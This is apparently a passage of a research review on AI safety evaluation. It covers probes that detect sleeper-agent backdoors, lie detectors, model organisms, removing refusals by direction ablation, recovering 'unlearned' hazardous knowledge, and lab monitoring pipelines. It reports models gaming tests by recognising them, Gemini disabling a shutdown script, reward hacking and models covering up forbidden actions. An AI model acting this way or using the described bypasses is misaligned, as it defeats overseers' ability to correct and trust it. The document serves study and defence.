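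One reader asked whether the probe was needed, since one could simply ask the model. The researchers tested this by ending each prompt with a yes-or-no question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and using the relative probability of "yes" as the score. This score did no better than chance, so for this model the activations contained information that was missing from its answers. In its hidden reasoning, the model usually decided to answer "no" to protect its goal. It sometimes said it was doing something dangerous, but about as often on harmless questions as on those where it was going to write vulnerable code.

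### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Later studies looked at whether model organisms in general are unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, October 2025) examined 33 of them. Some had been trained to treat false facts as true, some to give bad medical or financial advice, some to hide a secret word, and one to prefer cats. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They then converted this difference into words, or added it to the model's activations while it generated text.

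The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cake. An AI agent that received these results and could send each model five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without these results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

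Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. When they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction to their original values, its predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, in two of three models, improved on ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, and when the mix was half ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the aim of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

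None of these models had a trigger like the sleeper agents', so the study supports Anthropic's suspicion only indirectly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested it more directly by building the same 2023/2024 backdoor into a very small model. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the original and the backdoored model and found a feature that was active only on prompts with the trigger. It was active on just a quarter of those prompts, but this was the most the method allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts had the trigger.

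### The model organism lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing in ordinary text, though easy, does not reliably make model organisms realistic. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The current version of the study covers 61 models, up from the 54 presented at the machine learning conference ICML.

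A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the training was adjusted until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools found the quirk still varied widely with the training method. The ranking of the methods also differed between quirks and between the two base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation.

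One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons and clearly more accurate in two others, with no real difference in the remaining four. This may conflict less with the earlier result than it seems to, because in the study by Minder and colleagues, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in one Llama model. Some of the traces may therefore have faded because the model had learned less.

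Two other ways of making the models worked better. The first built the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, so the model learned it along with everything else. This usually produced some of the hardest models to read. The second trained a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on such copies, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. A copy learns from text in its teacher's ordinary style, which may be why it lacks the traces that unnatural training data leaves.

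These models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. But the results show that a tool's success on one model organism can depend heavily on how that model happened to be made.

### Audits that erase what they measure

Model organisms can also be too fragile. In a 2026 forum study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to follow hidden instructions encoded in the prompt and to deny doing so. The model followed them 81% of the time and admitted it in under 1% of cases. The researchers then applied a published honesty technique that trains a model to admit its wrong answers. Admissions rose to 59%, an apparent success.

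However, after honesty training, the model followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time. Most of its confessions were about something it no longer did, and it also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Training on just 500 examples of ordinary instruction data made it follow the hidden instructions about as rarely, so honesty training wasn't necessary for the reduction.

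One commenter found this unsurprising because the inserted behaviour is of no use in the later training. A model's learned false belief about a well-known person lasted somewhat better, but the same kind of ordinary training still cut it from 77% to 29%. The backdoors in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* mostly survived similar training, so fragility also depends on how the researchers made the model. Anyone testing an audit that involves fine-tuning therefore has to measure the hidden behaviour again after the fine-tuning.

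### Whether lie detectors generalise

Most research on detecting deception since the note has been about lies, statements a model makes while believing the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they instructed 31 open models to lie about facts the models knew. For the second, they trained 13 model organisms with hidden habits, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, that the models deny when asked. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth.

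The table gives the median balanced accuracy on both kinds of lie for the same underlying models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
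| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Both probes' AUROC fell only to 0.75, so the probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often but had the wrong threshold. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, reached 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

They also instructed an ordinary model to behave like one of the trained liars. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on it, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's drop in performance. The probe trained on true and false statements was at chance even on this model, so it probably fails on this type of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it.

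Detectors have the same difficulty when no model organism is involved. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put ordinary open models under pressure to lie, then fine-tuned Gemma models to recognise the lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, while one trained on factual lies failed on role-play. They conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

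*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by language models. In one part of the collection, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this part, which means it rated an honest answer as more likely to be a lie than an actual lie 88% of the time. In nearly all these lies, the model says "I don't know", and a check for such a denial that doesn't use the activations scores 0.916.

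Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared lies with honest denials in the same words. They checked every result against 1,000 random directions, much as Anthropic had done. On two of four models, the directions they had derived from deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random ones when the wording was the same. Without the check against random directions, a detector of wording could have been mistaken for a detector of lies.

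EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, found that each of five linear probes ranked honest statements as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. The group got much better results by using a small language model as a judge to check the claims in the transcript. But this method mainly detects false statements, and the group doubts that it can help when the model being tested has information that the judge lacks.

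Poor results can also come from wrong labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model trained to say something false may only have learned a reflex, in which case there is no lie to detect. They think many of the difficulties of evaluating a deception detector also apply when researchers question a model instead of probing it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the truth they were supposedly hiding, so a detector that finds no deception in such a model may be right.

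The best counter-evidence comes from models that were not built as tests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models trained to censor political subjects. Qwen3, for example, often makes false statements about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answers correctly, so it has the knowledge. When asked to judge their own answers, the censored models did almost as well as an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

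Simple methods can therefore work on dishonesty that arose in commercial training. But this dishonesty consists of false statements about public facts, and unlike the sleeper agent, the models evidently don't cover it up when asked. A model that hides a goal of its own might be much harder to catch.

### Sound measurements on unrepresentative models

Nobody has refuted the 99.3% result, which Anthropic claimed only for its own sleeper agents. Anthropic's checks largely explain it, since they showed that the backdoor dominated the model's activations. The later studies give readers less reason to infer that a simple probe would catch deception in general, although probes did work on the censored Qwen3 models. Nobody has tested probes on a capable model that came to hide a goal of its own without anyone training it to, because no such model is known.

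An unrepresentative test model is harder to notice than a measurement error. Cooney and colleagues also re-ran an earlier deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of harmless answers. Its published code set the threshold from scores for single tokens instead of whole answers, and correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. Re-running Anthropic's experiment would reveal no such error. Its weakness shows only when someone makes the test models differently.

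The same applies to techniques that change a model. Unlearning looked more thorough on facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, and a removal method may look thorough only because the inserted behaviour was fragile. A percentage measured on one kind of model organism is evidence about that kind. To rely on it for a real model, a developer needs a separate argument that the two are alike in the relevant respect.

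## How informal findings reach the field

Four of these quick studies appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, or on the Alignment Forum, a closely linked site for alignment research. They are Arditi and Chughtai's study of RMU, Kissane and colleagues' work on base models, the Confirm Labs check, and the first account of the refusal direction.

Alignment researchers often publish on online forums. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the main site for preprints (papers shared before or without peer review). Most forum posts came from one person or a small team, while some of the papers had more than 60 authors. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so experiments on particular safety techniques were not yet typical forum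 material. Kirchner and colleagues thought that researchers used forums to exchange ideas faster, but that this left the literature scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate.

### From forum post to conference paper

The refusal study is the best-documented example, because it went from forum post to conference paper within a year. It grew out of work in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and continued in the MATS programme, where Arditi and Chughtai later wrote about RMU. On 27 April 2024, Arditi and his co-authors published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* as a preview of a coming paper.

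They added a section on related work the next day, after a discussion in the comments, to separate their findings from established ones. The section makes the new contribution look smaller and more precise. Other researchers had already found directions by taking a difference in means and used them to change what a model does. One group had erased a concept, either part of speech or gender bias, at every layer of a model. Another had made a model refuse more by adding a direction. An earlier attempt to stop refusals in the same way had changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but not the text it wrote freely. The new result was that removing one direction stops refusals in free text, in many different models.

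The paper was on arXiv by 18 June, less than eight weeks after the post. Arditi and colleagues presented it that summer at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, and then at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The two people thanked in the post for conversations and review were now co-authors.

The paper by Arditi and colleagues reported more thorough tests than their earlier forum post but kept the mistake about base models. In an appendix, they write that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". An experiment in the same appendix might have made them doubt this. They ran harmful and harmless requests through base models and measured how closely the activations matched the chat model's refusal direction. The match was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models, and they concluded that fine-tuning uses a representation that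 already exists. But they gave the base models each request without the chat-like prompt that Kissane and colleagues later used. Another forum post corrected the claim three months after the preprint.

### A fallback idea with 400 citations

Neel Nanda, who supervised the study, later wrote a review of it under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in which he says he was wrong to expect little from the result. The single direction was Arditi's fallback idea after the search for a circuit. Nanda already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, so another example didn't seem important to him.

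By the time of the review, the paper had more than 400 citations, more than any other that Nanda had supervised through MATS. He says that it inspired at least some research at every frontier lab, and that for a while people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to mechanistic interpretability. He thinks it succeeded mainly because it had a compelling application. Anyone can see that a model has stopped refusing, the effect is hard to fake, and standard interpretability methods produce it easily.

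Apart from the citation count, these are Nanda's impressions of a project he supervised. They are more believable because he also reports what went wrong. He often meets people who think the paper introduced steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The post had listed earlier work on them since the day after it was published, and *Base LLMs refuse too* credits the technique to a 2023 study. Nanda concludes that he and his co-authors "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader finding that concepts are often single directions.

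A quick correction in the text doesn't reach people who know a study only by its headline. The paper kept the phrase "a single direction", which Joad and colleagues still disputed in the title of their 2026 paper.

### What later papers kept

The RMU study remained a forum post, but at least two papers cited it within three months. One of them, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, by Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy, keeps the original caveats, reporting that ablation recovers a significant fraction of the knowledge and that noise explains some of RMU's effect.

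Farrell, Lau and Conmy also used the finding, which came from a few days' work on a single pair of models, to test their own unlearning method. Their method finds features in a sparse autoencoder that respond to biology and, whenever one becomes active, sets it to a large negative value. They worried that it might work the way RMU does, by detecting the subject and then disturbing the model's activations. So they still intervened when biology features became active, but changed random features instead. In Gemma 2 2B, the unlearning became much less effective, so the choice of features mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random features worked just as well, which suggests that noise was enough.

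Arditi and Chughtai's post reports that the RMU model scored 54.2% on biology after they removed RMU's noise. Łucki and colleagues compare this score with the 64.7% the model reached after their own ablation, but they describe the earlier work as the ablation of a single refusal direction. The comparison of scores is still valid, but a reader who knows the post only through this description would conclude that RMU hides knowledge by refusing.

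Du and colleagues also omit a caveat about base models. They write that Kissane and colleagues had shown that refusal directions can transfer from chat models to base models, but they don't mention the exception, LLaMA 1. Their own experiments include Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models that had fitted the pattern, but not LLaMA 1. They cite Arditi and colleagues when they introduce these two models, although both appear in Kissane and colleagues' post and the smallest model in Arditi and colleagues' study had 1.8 billion parameters, so that study didn't include Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Even so, Du and colleagues contributed more than an accurate summary would have, because they also ran the reverse test.

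No paper appears to cite the Confirm Labs post *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, but its attack method reached the literature separately. Confirm Labs published the method as a paper the same month, and Łucki and colleagues adapted it to attack unlearned models. The post's finding about refusals of harmless prompts stayed on the forum.

These few citations aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that later researchers are more likely to repeat a caveat when they need it for their own experiments. Farrell, Lau and Conmy had to understand how much of RMU's effect came from noise, whereas Łucki and colleagues needed only a score to compare with theirs.

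### Labels for early work

Researchers often state how much work went into a post. Arditi and Chughtai open *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* by calling it an informal research note based on a few days' exploration. Kissane and colleagues call their post a "short research output" and put off a full review of related work until they turn it into a paper. Anthropic published its study of simple probes as an "Alignment Note", a label it uses for early-stage research.

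With such labels, researchers can publish a result without first spending months on it and still warn readers not to rely on it too much. But the labels disappear when somebody cites the work, so "Arditi and Chughtai (2024)" looks like a reference to a finished paper. Kissane and colleagues partly solved this problem by supplying a ready-made citation that names the Alignment Forum as the place of publication.

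Researchers who label their own work carefully can still overstate someone else's. A footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites a recent Anthropic research update as suggesting that a single direction also mediates sleeper-agent behaviour. The update is evidently the note on simple probes, published the same month. Anthropic had shown only that a direction predicts when the model will misbehave, not that the behaviour depends on it.

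### Mentors, shared code and a small circle

Several of these studies came out of MATS, which gives new researchers a project and an experienced supervisor. Nanda supervised the refusal study there, and Ethan Perez's group produced the RMU note. Farrell and Lau also did their work on sparse autoencoders in the programme. A short supervised project is well suited to quickly checking someone else's method, particularly when the developers have released their code and models.

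Several of the same people contributed to more than one of these studies. Arditi led the refusal study and the RMU study, and Kissane and colleagues thank him for discussions. Conmy supervised the work on base models and the work on sparse autoencoders, and Chughtai helped with early experiments for the latter. Arditi and Chughtai thank Fabien Roger, who three months later published the test that retrains a model on some facts and checks it on others.

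In a group this small, a finding can reach the people best able to use it within weeks, without a journal or even a paper. The group's size also means that some of the follow-up work isn't fully independent, since the people doing it had discussed the idea with those who first proposed it. Researchers outside the group depend much more on searching, so they can miss informal findings. Reassuringly, Łucki and colleagues, who worked at ETH Zurich and Princeton, found the RMU post and built on it.

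Released code spreads a finding beyond people who know one another. Arditi and his co-authors published a notebook that demonstrates their method, and Nanda thinks libraries and tutorials written by other people were a large part of the reason so many outsiders adopted the method.

### What comments can and can't correct

Forum comments can correct a study within hours. Readers' comments led to the related-work section of the refusal post, and Kissane and colleagues credited earlier evidence of refusals in base models on the day they published. In both cases the researchers had posted before fully checking what others had done. A journal's reviewers might have caught these omissions before publication, but that would probably have happened months later.

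Comments also bring out work that would otherwise stay unpublished. Under *Breaking circuit breakers*, one commenter had thought of a weaker version of the attack but never run it. The critic who found the evidence too thin had tried training against similar attacks and offered to share the old code. This critic also thought that a firmer conclusion would take more effort, perhaps more than it was worth, and was glad that Confirm Labs had published the check as it was. This is a good argument for informal publication, because a negative result that takes two days to produce may never appear if publishing it requires two months of writing a paper.

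Developers don't have to reply to a forum post or change their paper because of one. Members of the RMU team answered Arditi and Chughtai, but the circuit-breakers paper kept its main claim when it appeared at a conference months after the Confirm Labs check.

Most comments arrive soon after a post appears, when nobody knows whether the result will hold up. LessWrong therefore runs an annual review, in which members look back at posts from an earlier year and vote on which still seem valuable. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and that 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The top 50 posts go into a permanent collection.

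Retrospectives like Nanda's are rare in academic publishing, and conference papers offer no comparable occasion for authors to explain what they misjudged. But only about 4% of the posts received both a review and a positive vote total. The review also covers every subject on the forum, from philosophy to fiction, and members vote on a post's value, so a high rank doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the experiments.

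### Missing data on citations and replication

Nobody seems to have measured how often papers cite forum posts, or keep the posts' caveats when they do. Kirchner and colleagues counted posts and papers but not the citations between them. *What holds AI safety together*, a study of who publishes with whom, leaves out citations because it found no convincing way to adjust the counts for time in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and because a citation can express either agreement or disagreement.

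The forum lists links between its own posts. By March 2026, 29 posts and comments had linked to the refusal post, and five posts had linked to the study of base models. These lists leave out citations in papers, so they don't measure a post's influence outside the forum.

Searching for earlier work is hard too. When Kirchner and colleagues plotted their collection by year, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019. They suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research, and it flagged another 4,621. Many of these may be false alarms, since the classifier's AUROC was only 0.75. But the corrected count rose about as quickly as the number of forum posts, so the drop had come from gaps in the collection. If people whose whole project was to gather the literature missed so much of it, a researcher with a few days for a quick study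 will often miss relevant work too.

There is also no good data on whether researchers benefit from replicating each other's work. The cases here suggest that a check earns more recognition if it produces a tool. The refusal study gave people a way to alter a model with little compute and received hundreds of citations, and people used the Confirm Labs attack but not its refusal measurements. If this is typical, researchers have little incentive to publish a check that only shows a technique works less well than its developers thought.

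### Whether to publish a way around a safeguard

A study that shows how a safety technique fails can also help people who want to defeat it. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* has a section on this, in which Arditi and his co-authors argued that their method introduced no new risk, because others had already removed safety training cheaply by fine-tuning and the base models were public. They hoped that more evidence of how fragile the safeguards are would lead to better ones and inform decisions about releasing more powerful models. Within five days, a forum post answering questions about SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, had linked to their work.

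Nanda had thought publishing was clearly fine because anyone who really wanted a model without refusals could fine-tune one, and a single such person could share it with everyone else. In his review, he admits that he misjudged the demand. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have "abliterated" in their names, a reference to an adaptation of the technique, and three of them have more than 100,000 downloads. He thinks people adopted the technique because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, especially for those with little computing power.

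The original argument was right about what was possible before and after publication, but it left out how many more people would remove a model's refusals once doing so became easy. Still, the numbers don't measure harm. Some users only want a model that stops declining harmless requests, and a download count doesn't show what anyone did with the model. Nanda still believes jailbroken open models would have been available either way and that the effect on research matters more. He expects the paper made people more aware of how fragile these safeguards are, but doesn't know whether this changed any decisions.

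Publication also helped defenders. Nanda counts ReFAT among his favourite follow-ups, and its developers could hardly have designed it without knowing about the direction.

The RMU note has no section on ethics, even though it describes how to recover answers about hazardous biology. The risk was small, because the method requires the original Zephyr model, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The case for publishing both studies therefore depends on something that was already public, either the untreated model or another way to undo the safeguard. Researchers who find an easy way around a closed model's safeguards can't make the same argument, and would have good reason to tell the developer first.

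## Checking the mechanism before adopting a technique

In most of the six cases, outsiders found the weakness after the developers had published their technique. The developers could have run many of the same tests before publishing, since they had the treated model, the original model and the code. But developers don't have time to test for every possible flaw, so they have to choose which to test for first.

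### Choosing which doubt to test first

Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. Chris Olah (2021) describes it in *Research Taste Exercises* as roughly the ability to choose good problems. *Two rules for good research taste* extends it to judging which papers are worth reading, and warns against choosing a method because its equations are attractive. Someone evaluating a safety technique already has a problem, so taste mostly means choosing which doubt about the technique to test first.

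In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda advises ranking experiments by how much information they yield per unit of time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer has two doubts about a technique, either of which would be enough to reject it if right. The first has a 40% chance of being right and takes an hour to test, while the second has a 60% chance and takes 40 hours. Testing the likelier doubt first takes 40 + 0.4 × 1 = 40.4 hours on average, compared with 1 + 0.6 × 40 = 25 hours when starting with the quick test.

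Nanda says he often dismisses a paper because he can see "a simple and boring explanation" that its authors never tested. He guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He also recommends asking how likely a result would be under each explanation, not only whether one's favourite explanation predicts it. For example, a WMDP score near chance is about equally likely whether a technique removed the knowledge or added noise. But the answers are much more likely to return after a researcher subtracts one vector if the technique added noise.

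### Simple methods and raw outputs

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind came to prefer simple methods. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. In hindsight, the team found this measure hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned far more by trying the tool on concrete tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on these features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The team now tries prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated, and compares new methods with these baselines.

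Reading the model's outputs is sometimes enough to find the mechanism. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an agent on mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

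Anyone who reads outputs should pick them at random, since it is easy to choose striking examples unintentionally. Nanda makes an exception for claims that something exists. Individual successful attacks on circuit breakers supported a claim of this kind, that such attacks exist.

### Six checks in order

The table lists six checks in a sensible order for a technique meant to remove a capability or behaviour. The costs are rough guesses for a model with about eight billion parameters.

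| Check | Cost | What a fail means | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 50 random outputs | An hour | The score fell because the model writes gibberish or stops answering | The model gives real but wrong answers, and may still have the knowledge |
| Compare activations before and after | Half a day | They change sharply only on the targeted text, which suggests a switch or added noise | There is no obvious switch, but a subtler one is possible |
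| Undo the simplest suspected change | A day | The behaviour returns, so the technique had suppressed it | That explanation is wrong or incomplete |
| Retrain on unrelated text | Two days | A fast return shows that the behaviour was still in the weights | The technique withstands this amount and kind of training |
| Repeat on other test models | A week | The result depends on one model or on how somebody made it | The result probably holds for similar models |
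| Measure harm to ordinary use | A day | Legitimate users pay for the protection | The cost is low, or the technique does very little |

Testers should compare the results of the third check with those of random changes of the same size. They should also give the same retraining to the original model and to a model that never had the knowledge, if one exists. They should score written answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

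The fifth check works better with a second model family than with a second copy of the same model, and with facts from pretraining than with facts added by fine-tuning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* holds work on toy models and model organisms to a higher standard because it is too easy to study quirks that don't generalise.

The last check can run alongside the others. It should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as the Confirm Labs test of circuit breakers did.

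### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company develops an unlearning method called Sieve and claims that it removes hazardous knowledge from a model. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the model's score on the hazardous subject falls from 70% to 27%, while its score on general knowledge falls only from 65% to 64%.

A tester first reads 50 random answers and finds that 47 are fluent and wrong, so Sieve doesn't simply make the model write gibberish. Next, the tester compares activations in the treated and untreated models. From layer 12 onwards, their cosine similarity is 0.99 on ordinary text but only 0.75 on hazardous questions, so something in the treated model reacts to the subject.

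The simplest explanation is that Sieve adds one fixed vector. The tester estimates this vector from the difference in means and ablates it, and the score rises to 38%. None of 20 random directions raises it above 28%. The recovery is

(38 − 27) / (70 − 27) = 11 / 43 ≈ 26%

After 100 steps of fine-tuning on cooking recipes, the score rises to 61%, a recovery of 34 / 43, or about 79%. The same training leaves the original model at 70% and a model that never learned the subject at 26%. Written answers recover about as well. The recipes can't have taught the model the hazardous subject, so the claim of removal is false for most of what the test measures, even though the score before fine-tuning might suggest that three quarters of the knowledge was gone. Finding this out took less than four days.

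On a second model, Sieve lowers the score from 68% to 28%, and the recipes bring it back only to 42%, recovering 14 of the 40 lost points, or 35%. The other 26 points may be gone, or they may need more training to return. In the last check, accuracy on harmless questions from a neighbouring subject drops from 66% to 51%, which would matter to students.

The company shouldn't treat Sieve as sufficient reason to publish the first model's weights. It might still use Sieve in a chatbot whose users can only send prompts, but the company would have to test resistance to prompt attacks separately, because none of the six checks measures it.

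### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

The third check relies on an intervention. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, found that an intervention can have the expected effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They studied activation patching between two prompts, A and B, whose activations are a and b. The researcher chooses a direction v of length 1 and gives b the same component along v as a:

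patched b = b + (a·v − b·v) v

If the model now responds to B as it would to A, it seems to use v to tell the two prompts apart. But v can be the sum of two largely unrelated directions. The prompts differ along the first, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, but this difference doesn't affect later layers. The second is dormant, so changing its value could change the output, but that value is nearly the same for both prompts.

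Suppose that an activation has two numbers and that later layers respond only to the second. Prompt A gives (5, 1), prompt B gives (0, 1), and v is (0.6, 0.8). The components along v are 3.8 and 0.8, so the patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to b:

(0, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (1.8, 3.4)

The second number has changed from 1 to 3.4, a value neither prompt would produce, and this changes the output. Patching either number alone would not change the output, because later layers don't use the first and the second is the same for both prompts.

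Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which provably can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. They still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

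A direction from the residual stream passed the same tests. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. With the disconnected part removed, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all later computation must pass through, and not relying only on a change in the output. They found the illusion strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

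This is fairly reassuring for the RMU and refusal studies, which worked in the residual stream and took averages instead of searching freely for whatever changed the output. The illusion threatens explanations of how a technique works, and any repair that a developer designs around such an explanation. It matters less when an intervention gets past a safeguard, because the safeguard has failed whether or not the model normally uses that pathway. It also doesn't cast doubt on the finding that RMU left most of the biology knowledge in the model, since a subtraction can't supply answers.

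### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

An intervention can also be too fragile to support a general conclusion. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat Anthropic's experiments on steering a model with sparse autoencoder features. The basic result held. Amplifying a coffee feature in layer 18 made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

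The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer and the strength. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers often did little. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" turned out to respond to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such failures are. They think finding a few easily is reason enough for concern if people want to use the method for safety. A tester who had tried the layer 29 feature only on sentences about drinks would have accepted its label, so testers should also try interventions in cases where they should have no effect.

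Ronge and colleagues also point out a weakness in an Anthropic test in which steering within a certain range hardly lowered a model's general ability. The test didn't measure whether the steering had its intended effect, so the model may have kept its ability because the steering did very little. The sixth check has the same weakness unless someone compares harm with benefit.

Benchmark scores don't establish what a feature represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three candidate reasoning features in a Gemma model. One left the model's score on competition mathematics unchanged at 26.7%, and the other two lowered it to 20% and 10%. A higher score would have been weak evidence that the features represent reasoning, because simple changes of wording can improve these scores without improving the reasoning.

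### How laboratories use internal evidence

AI companies already use evidence from inside their models, mainly to audit and monitor them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an early case involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before its release, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. This result, based on outputs alone, was false because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Interpretability researchers partly corrected it with a simple intervention. They subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

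In 2026 Anthropic added tools that turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

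The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, which is a good answer for those cases but would be hard to do for every alarm in a system that runs continuously.

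Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models are doing, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that investigators want to know what models were "thinking" when they carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Monitors based on turning activations into text already run in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

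OpenAI also uses internal evidence as one part of a larger system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes on activations as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Probes suit the first layer because they take little enough compute to run on everything. Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells tools of this kind, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that probes can detect when an agent is gaming its task.

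All these uses concern how particular models behave. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which is closer to checking a technique before adopting it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as ways to measure alignment.

### Whether to require mechanism checks

The best argument for requiring these checks is that they take little work and can prevent serious mistakes. The RMU study took a few days. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and may leave out other safeguards if it wrongly believes that the model's dangerous knowledge is gone.

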